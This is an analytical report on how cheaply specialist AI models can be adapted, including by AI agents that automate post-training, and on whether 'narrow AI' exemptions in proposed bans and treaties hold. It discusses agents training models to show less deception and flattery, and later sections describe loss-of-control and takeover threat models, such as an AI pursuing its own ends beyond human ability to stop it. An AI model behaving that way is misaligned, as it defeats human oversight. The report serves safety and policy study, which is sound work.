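*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's work better. DataMaster keeps a tree of the ways it has tried to prepare data and records what it learned from each. AutoTrainess gives the agent separate procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing. RSI-Dojo instead generates many practice tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training well while relying less on the surrounding software.

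### Agents and researchers on the same problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to show less of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw each other's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

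The agents couldn't use training data generated by themselves or any larger model. This rule matters for measuring adaptation because an agent that writes the training examples can pass its own skills to the model being adapted.

For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1.0, it has achieved 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%, of the possible improvement. For each problem, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these percentages across three to five tests, so a method that achieves 80% on two tests and 0% on a third scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

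The agents found methods that worked for all ten problems. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers.

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours each to write a proposal but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. The scoring is also hard on untested ideas, because failing to improve one test brings the whole score to zero. For three of the seven problems the researchers worked on, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.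 The result is good evidence that agents can search for adaptations effectively, but not that they have better ideas than people.

The price difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960, a little less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also need processors for training. In an earlier Anthropic project, model fees and training together cost $22 per agent-hour, or about $18,000 for 800 hours of work.

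An agent can also adapt a model more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained model came close to the released one on the ten problems. Published projects use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for similar training, but they aim at much more than these ten problems.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the ten problems and built the tests, which can be a large share of the work, but they had little to do once the agents began. The agents started each new attempt in a fresh session and carried over what they had learned in a file of notes. Giving an agent a researcher's idea as its starting point didn't improve its results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures with very little human help.

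### The cost depends on who does the adapting

Between September 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's agents went from 9.9% to 23.2% on PostTrainBench. The base models, the hardware and the time limit were the same for every agent. Adaptation cost is therefore easier to interpret as a property of a model and an adapter together. For an adapter A, the best performance within a budget becomes

P(M, A, T, b) = the score that A gets from model M on task T at a cost of at most b.

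VTAB varies the model and holds the adaptation procedure nearly fixed, so it mostly measures models. PostTrainBench instead varies the procedure and holds the models nearly fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark's average score as a measure of general competence at post-training, which is a skill of the agent doing the training. The score also depends on the software around the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own software and 7.7% with an open alternative.

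In theory, the minimum adaptation a model needs doesn't depend on who adapts it. A better adapter gets closer to that minimum or reaches it with less work, so how much it lowers the measurement depends on the unit. Suppose that fine-tuning the hospital's model to summarise letters takes 40 hours of work and $30 of computing. With an engineer at $150 an hour, the total is $6,030. With an agent that takes the same 40 hours at $4 an hour, the total is $190, lower by a factor of about 30. The hospital still needs its 10,000 letters, and the number of changed parameters is the same.

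A specialist that takes many examples or much compute to adapt today could therefore take far less later, without any change to the specialist. A developer who measures these requirements at release should say which adapter they used, and repeat the measurement when much better ones appear. The same applies to adaptation budgets that a regulator might set, because better agents could reach higher performance within a fixed number of examples or FLOP.

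There are limits to how far adaptation costs will fall. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) observes that complete post-training at the level of the leading models is becoming less accessible because it takes so many resources. Adapting a model to a single task could still take few resources. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early tests that AI can't yet automate AI research and development as a whole, which involves far more than fine-tuning a small model for a known test.

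These agents also adapted only language models, which have plenty of public software and training data. An agent might shorten the engineering needed to adapt a weather model such as Aurora, but it couldn't replace missing measurements of ocean waves.

### Why a specialist can't start the process

Even the most capable agents in these experiments worked on targets that people had set. A specialist model without goals or tools is much further from directing its own adaptation. The genome model Evo 2, for example, computes nothing until someone sends it an input.

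Evo 2 can't begin any of the four steps. It has no goal that would lead it to seek a new skill. It can generate DNA, but it can't search for a collection of medical letters or write down what it would need to learn. It can't run a training program, and its parameters stay the same unless other software changes them. It also can't check an update, because someone has to supply the test and the correct answers.

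Learning from examples in a prompt still depends on someone supplying the examples. Evo 2 inferred rules only from prompts that Breslow and colleagues had prepared. A low adaptation cost means the model needs little of this work, but it doesn't make the model start the work itself.

A developer could automate part of the process. For instance, a program might fine-tune a weather model every night on the latest measurements and keep the new version only if its forecasts improve. The combined system would then update itself, but only for the task the developer chose.

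Connecting the specialist to a capable agent makes a bigger difference, because the agent could notice that a job requires a skill the specialist lacks, gather data, fine-tune the specialist and test it. The combined system could then adapt itself, and the agent or the person directing it would supply the goal. The specialist would contribute only its parameters, and the easier it is to adapt, the less work the agent would have to do.

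## Whether a cheaply adapted specialist is narrow for safety purposes

People and AI agents can adapt a specialist model, even though it can't start its own adaptation. This matters for proposals that restrict general AI and leave narrow systems alone, because they rely on narrow systems staying narrow. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist. Any such law has to define which systems it restricts.

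### What the proposals mean by narrow

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposes that a large collection of AI services could do the work people expect from a single all-purpose agent. He defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client", and says they typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Such a system is limited by its task rather than its knowledge. His main example is machine translation, where a good system has to know something about sport, chemistry and human motives but only turns one string of text into another.

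Drexler treats adaptation mainly as work done during development. He separates learning from competence, so a released system can be "a fixed, stable software object" that does its job without learning, while separate development services build new skills. He also expected the "bounded scope of transfer learning" to be one reason why broad AI systems would consist of specialised parts, and pointed out that transferring skills was hard even between similar games. Pretrained language models have since weakened this reason a good deal. They have also made his translation example less reassuring, because the same model turns text into text whether it is instructed to translate or to write malware.

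In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines narrow and general-purpose AI partly by how they adapt. Narrow AI "requires retraining for new tasks" and lacks "transfer learning ability", whereas general-purpose AI is "adaptable to various tasks" and can learn new ones while it operates. He doesn't say how much retraining a system must need to count as narrow, and some systems in the earlier experiments fit the definitions badly. The photograph classifiers read digits without retraining, since only their input and the meaning of their labels changed. Evo 2 picked up rules from examples in its prompt. Taken literally, the definitions would make both at least partly general. Aguirre also lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, as general-purpose. But MuZero trains a separate network for each board game, so its training method adapts to new games while the finished chess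 network still plays only chess.

Aguirre judges systems by their autonomy and intelligence as well as their generality. He sees the greatest danger in systems that are high in all three, and wants their developers to face strict liability. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. According to a chapter on the Keep the Future Human website, many designs lie between totally narrow and fully general.

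Draft international agreements rely more on computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A technical body could also allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. "Narrow" is not among the twenty terms the draft defines.

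This draft deals with adaptation more directly than Drexler or Aguirre do. It counts fine-tuning as training, and limits further training of any model that predates the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and adaptation can take far less. The hospital that fine-tuned a model on discharge letters needed only about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, they could finish the hospital's fine-tuning in under four minutes.

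Scher and colleagues justify the lower limit by observing that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. Those models had little training in total, so we can't infer from them what a small amount of fine-tuning can do to a large specialist. Training the largest Evo 2 took more than twice the agreement's upper limit, so a new model of that size would need an exemption. Unless the exemption came with conditions, anyone with the model's parameters could then fine-tune it with little compute and without approval. Scher and colleagues do warn that a method that made much better use of fine-tuning would endanger the agreement.

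*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. It cites a proposal to share the benefits of "safe AI systems" while restricting "godlike" ones. That distinction raises the same difficulty, because a system that is safe when released can become dangerous after adaptation.

### How cheap adaptation undermines the label

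Suppose a company fine-tunes a large language model until it only translates recipes, then publishes the parameters. Tests of the released model find no other ability. Someone downloads it, fine-tunes it for an afternoon, and has a general assistant again. The company described the model accurately, but nobody could have predicted from that description what other people could do with it.

A model's behaviour on release shows the minimum people can get from it, not the maximum. Someone who wants to cause harm and has the parameters is limited by the cost of adapting the model. When that cost is far below what they can spend, a label based on released behaviour is a poor guide to the risk. A regulator who relies on the label can't correct the mistake later, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have copied.

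Good evidence supports part of this argument. Raghavendra and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make a language model much better at school mathematics. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't rely on leaving data out of training to keep a biological model narrow.

The weaker step is inferring that a specialist that is easy to adapt in general is also easy to adapt for dangerous purposes. The experiments that moved specialists into unrelated domains used tasks involving digits, film reviews, splice junctions and the like. They show that a specialist can be more flexible than you would expect from its training data. The conclusion that it could also become dangerous in an unrelated domain is a judgement, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

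### Why a cheap adaptation may add little risk

The person adapting the model may supply most of the capability, as with the learned frame for reading digits. Large enough random networks also applied every rule of a simple computing system correctly, but the information about those rules came from a trained codebook. In such cases the model is little more than a computer on which someone runs their own solution, and a person who already has the solution to a dangerous problem doesn't need the model. The experiments supporting this cover particular tasks, so a new task needs its own baseline from an untrained model.

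The first small improvement also need not lead to useful performance. Many harmful projects would require a long series of correct steps. Aguirre points out that a system has to get each of 20 steps right 97% of the time to complete them all in about half of its attempts. Evo 2 gave the right answer 41% of the time after 128 examples of a rule, and a system with that accuracy at each step would complete all 20 about once in 55 million attempts.

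But this calculation assumes that the system can't check a step and try again. If someone can easily recognise a success, even a poor model may be enough. With a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4%. Low accuracy therefore protects much better when failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect than when they are minor and obvious. It usually takes expert judgement to decide which case applies to a real threat.

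For most of today's specialists, the best reply may be that people can get general capabilities more easily from another model. Scher and colleagues note that the parameters of many large general models are already public, so it isn't feasible to stop people from using them. A fraudster who wants persuasive letters would use one of those models rather than try to teach a weather model to write.

This reply is weaker if restrictions on general AI succeed. If a treaty removed capable language models from circulation, a specialist that nobody would bother to misuse today might become the cheapest remaining option. An exemption for specialists could therefore be harmless when the treaty begins and turn into a loophole as capable general models disappear. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use, so at first it would change the available alternatives less than a complete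 ban would.

Restricting access can also keep adaptation expensive. A company that offers its model only over the internet can prevent customers from fine-tuning it, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. But withholding the parameters doesn't guarantee a high cost. Tsai and colleagues adapted a commercial image service for $23.04 using only its outputs, although the provider could have noticed or blocked their 23,800 queries. The protection also ends if someone steals or publishes the parameters. Whether such a service is narrow therefore depends partly on the provider's security.

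### The cost with the model and without it

For misuse, what matters is how much easier the model makes a dangerous task. We can write this as

saving = C(T, d without M) − C(T, d with M),

where M is the model, T is the task and d is the level of performance at which it becomes dangerous. Each C is the least a person would have to spend, including data, computation, labour and the search for a method that works. The cost with the model also includes getting hold of it. Without the model, the person may still use anything else that is available, including other models. The saving can't be negative, because a person who has the model is free to ignore it.

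This measure resembles the information measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, but it includes the work of finding the adaptation. That work is often the main obstacle to misuse, so money is a better unit than bits.

Suppose the digit-reading classifier must reach 92% accuracy. A linear classifier trained quickly on an ordinary laptop usually reaches this without any pretrained model. Training a frame to reprogram the photograph classifier takes far more computation, so someone who owned that classifier would do best not to use it, and the saving is zero. The saving is still zero at a higher target, because networks trained directly on the digits score over 99%, better than any of the reprogrammed classifiers.

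The same kind of network did slightly better on scarcer data, splice junctions in DNA. A reprogrammed model trained on photographs scored 95.3%, while the best network trained from scratch scored 93.3%. Reprogramming may therefore have saved some effort for a target of 95%, but that saving is specific to the task and target rather than a property of the model as a whole.

A language model can save far more. Llama 3 8B solved 46.5% of the GSM8K test problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. The fine-tuning took 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on a generous estimate. That costs about 40 cents at the processing speed Scher and colleagues assume and a rent of $2.50 to $3 per processor-hour.

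Someone without a language model would have to train one first. Repeating Llama's pretraining would take about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or $500,000 to $600,000 at the same prices, not counting data, engineers and failed runs. A small model trained mostly on mathematics might reach 46.5% for much less, but 40 cents is very unlikely to be enough. The same pretraining also helps with translation, programming and many other tasks, which is why language models produce large savings so widely.

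| Model, task and target | Without the model | With the model | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph classifier, digits at 92% | Almost free | Almost free | None |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K at 46.5%, no other language model available | At most about $600,000 in computation | About 40 cents | At most about $600,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K at 46.5%, similar models available | About 40 cents | About 40 cents | Almost none |

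The last row creates a problem for regulators. Suppose ten companies plan to publish equally capable models. If the other nine are available, each model saves a malicious user nothing, so a regulator who assessed them one at a time could approve all ten. Yet together they reduce the user's cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to almost nothing. A regulator deciding on a rule for all ten should compare a world with all of them to a world with none.

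The size of the saving is also a poor measure of risk on its own, because the risk depends on how many would-be attackers can afford the lower cost but not the higher one. A model that reduced the cost of an attack from $10 billion to $4 billion would save $6 billion, but very few groups could pay either price. A reduction from $200,000 to $2,000 saves much less but brings the attack within reach of a great many people.

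The costs of adapting the model and of taking another route are both hard to measure, because each measured figure is only an upper bound. If researchers work hard to adapt the model but make little effort to find another route, they will overestimate the saving, just as poorly tuning a baseline without pretraining exaggerates the value of pretraining. If they put too little effort into adapting the model, they will underestimate the saving and make the model look safer than it is. AI agents that reduce the labour needed for both routes can also raise or lower the saving.

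Researchers can run both sides of the comparison for school mathematics, but they can't carry out a serious attack to see what it costs. They can test harmless steps that resemble parts of the attack, and have to rely on judgement for the rest.

### Misuse and loss of control

The saving measures how much a model helps people who want to misuse it. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer stop it. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the harms from AI as an increasingly capable tool, but that systems that stop being passive tools might disempower humanity permanently.

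The absence of planning and action counts most in a specialist's favour here. Drexler argues that a system built for bounded tasks needn't seek resources or try to preserve itself, however capable it is, because doing so wouldn't help with those tasks. Aguirre's test leads to a similar conclusion, since a system with little autonomy lies outside his danger zone even if it is highly intelligent. For example, adapting a weather model to forecast waves changes what it predicts without giving it a goal that would lead it to act on its forecasts.

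A genome model such as Evo 2 is narrow with respect to loss of control, even though it can learn unrelated tasks from a prompt. It can't start anything by itself, and its trouble with many simple rules suggests that a few examples wouldn't turn it into a capable planner.

Misuse depends more on what the model can do in biology. Specialists generally seem easier to adapt to tasks close to their training, and for a genome model some of those tasks could be dangerous. A skilled biologist might not need the model to do anything else. The revoked American executive order reflected this concern by setting a lower computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Judging whether a given genome model makes a dangerous project cheaper requires the cost comparison, because performance on bit strings doesn't measure this.

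The verdicts can also be reversed. An agent that does all the purchasing for a large company would offer criminals almost nothing if strong security kept outsiders away from it and it couldn't do anything that a competent buyer couldn't. But it would make plans, spend money and work towards an open-ended goal with little supervision. Drexler warns of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations applied broad understanding to unconstrained profit maximisation.

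| System | Concern about misuse | Concern about loss of control | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph classifier that reads digits | None from reading digits | Very little | Experiments on digits; judgement about control |
| Genome model | Possibly serious, within biology | Little while it works alone | Experiments on adaptation; judgement about dangerous uses |
| Language model restricted to recipes, with public parameters | Serious if it is capable and alternatives are scarce | Depends on how easily people can make it an agent | Experiments on fine-tuning; judgement about the danger |
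| Secured purchasing agent | Little | Possibly serious | Judgement |

Easy adaptation can still matter for loss of control if the new task is to plan and act. People could probably turn the recipe translator into an agent with modest fine-tuning and some ordinary software, because it began as a general language model. A weather model would presumably need so much training that starting with a language model would be easier. Anyone worried about loss of control should directly measure how much work it takes to turn a model into an agent, because the work needed to adapt it to digits or bit strings is very weak evidence of this.

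A specialist can also become part of an agent without changing. An agent that can call a genome model has abilities that neither has alone, so an assessment has to cover the combination. Drexler raises a version of this problem when he warns that services working together might behave like an agent even if nobody intended it. He sees no clear line between agents and other systems, and calls for research into the conditions that would prevent such unintended behaviour.

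Scher and colleagues designed their agreement mainly to prevent an AI takeover, and expect it to help against misuse as well. Their exemption for specialised applications is easier to defend as a way of preventing takeover than of preventing misuse. A passive medical or climate model adds little takeover risk even if people can adapt it cheaply, as long as turning it into an agent remains expensive. To guard against misuse, the exemption needs a separate check of what the model makes easier to do in its own field.

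Drexler's proposal depends even less on specialists being hard to adapt. One of his services develops new services, so he intends new abilities to be easy to add. The collection can learn to do almost anything even if each finished service stays fixed. The collection's safety therefore depends on people continuing to choose which services to build and how to connect them.
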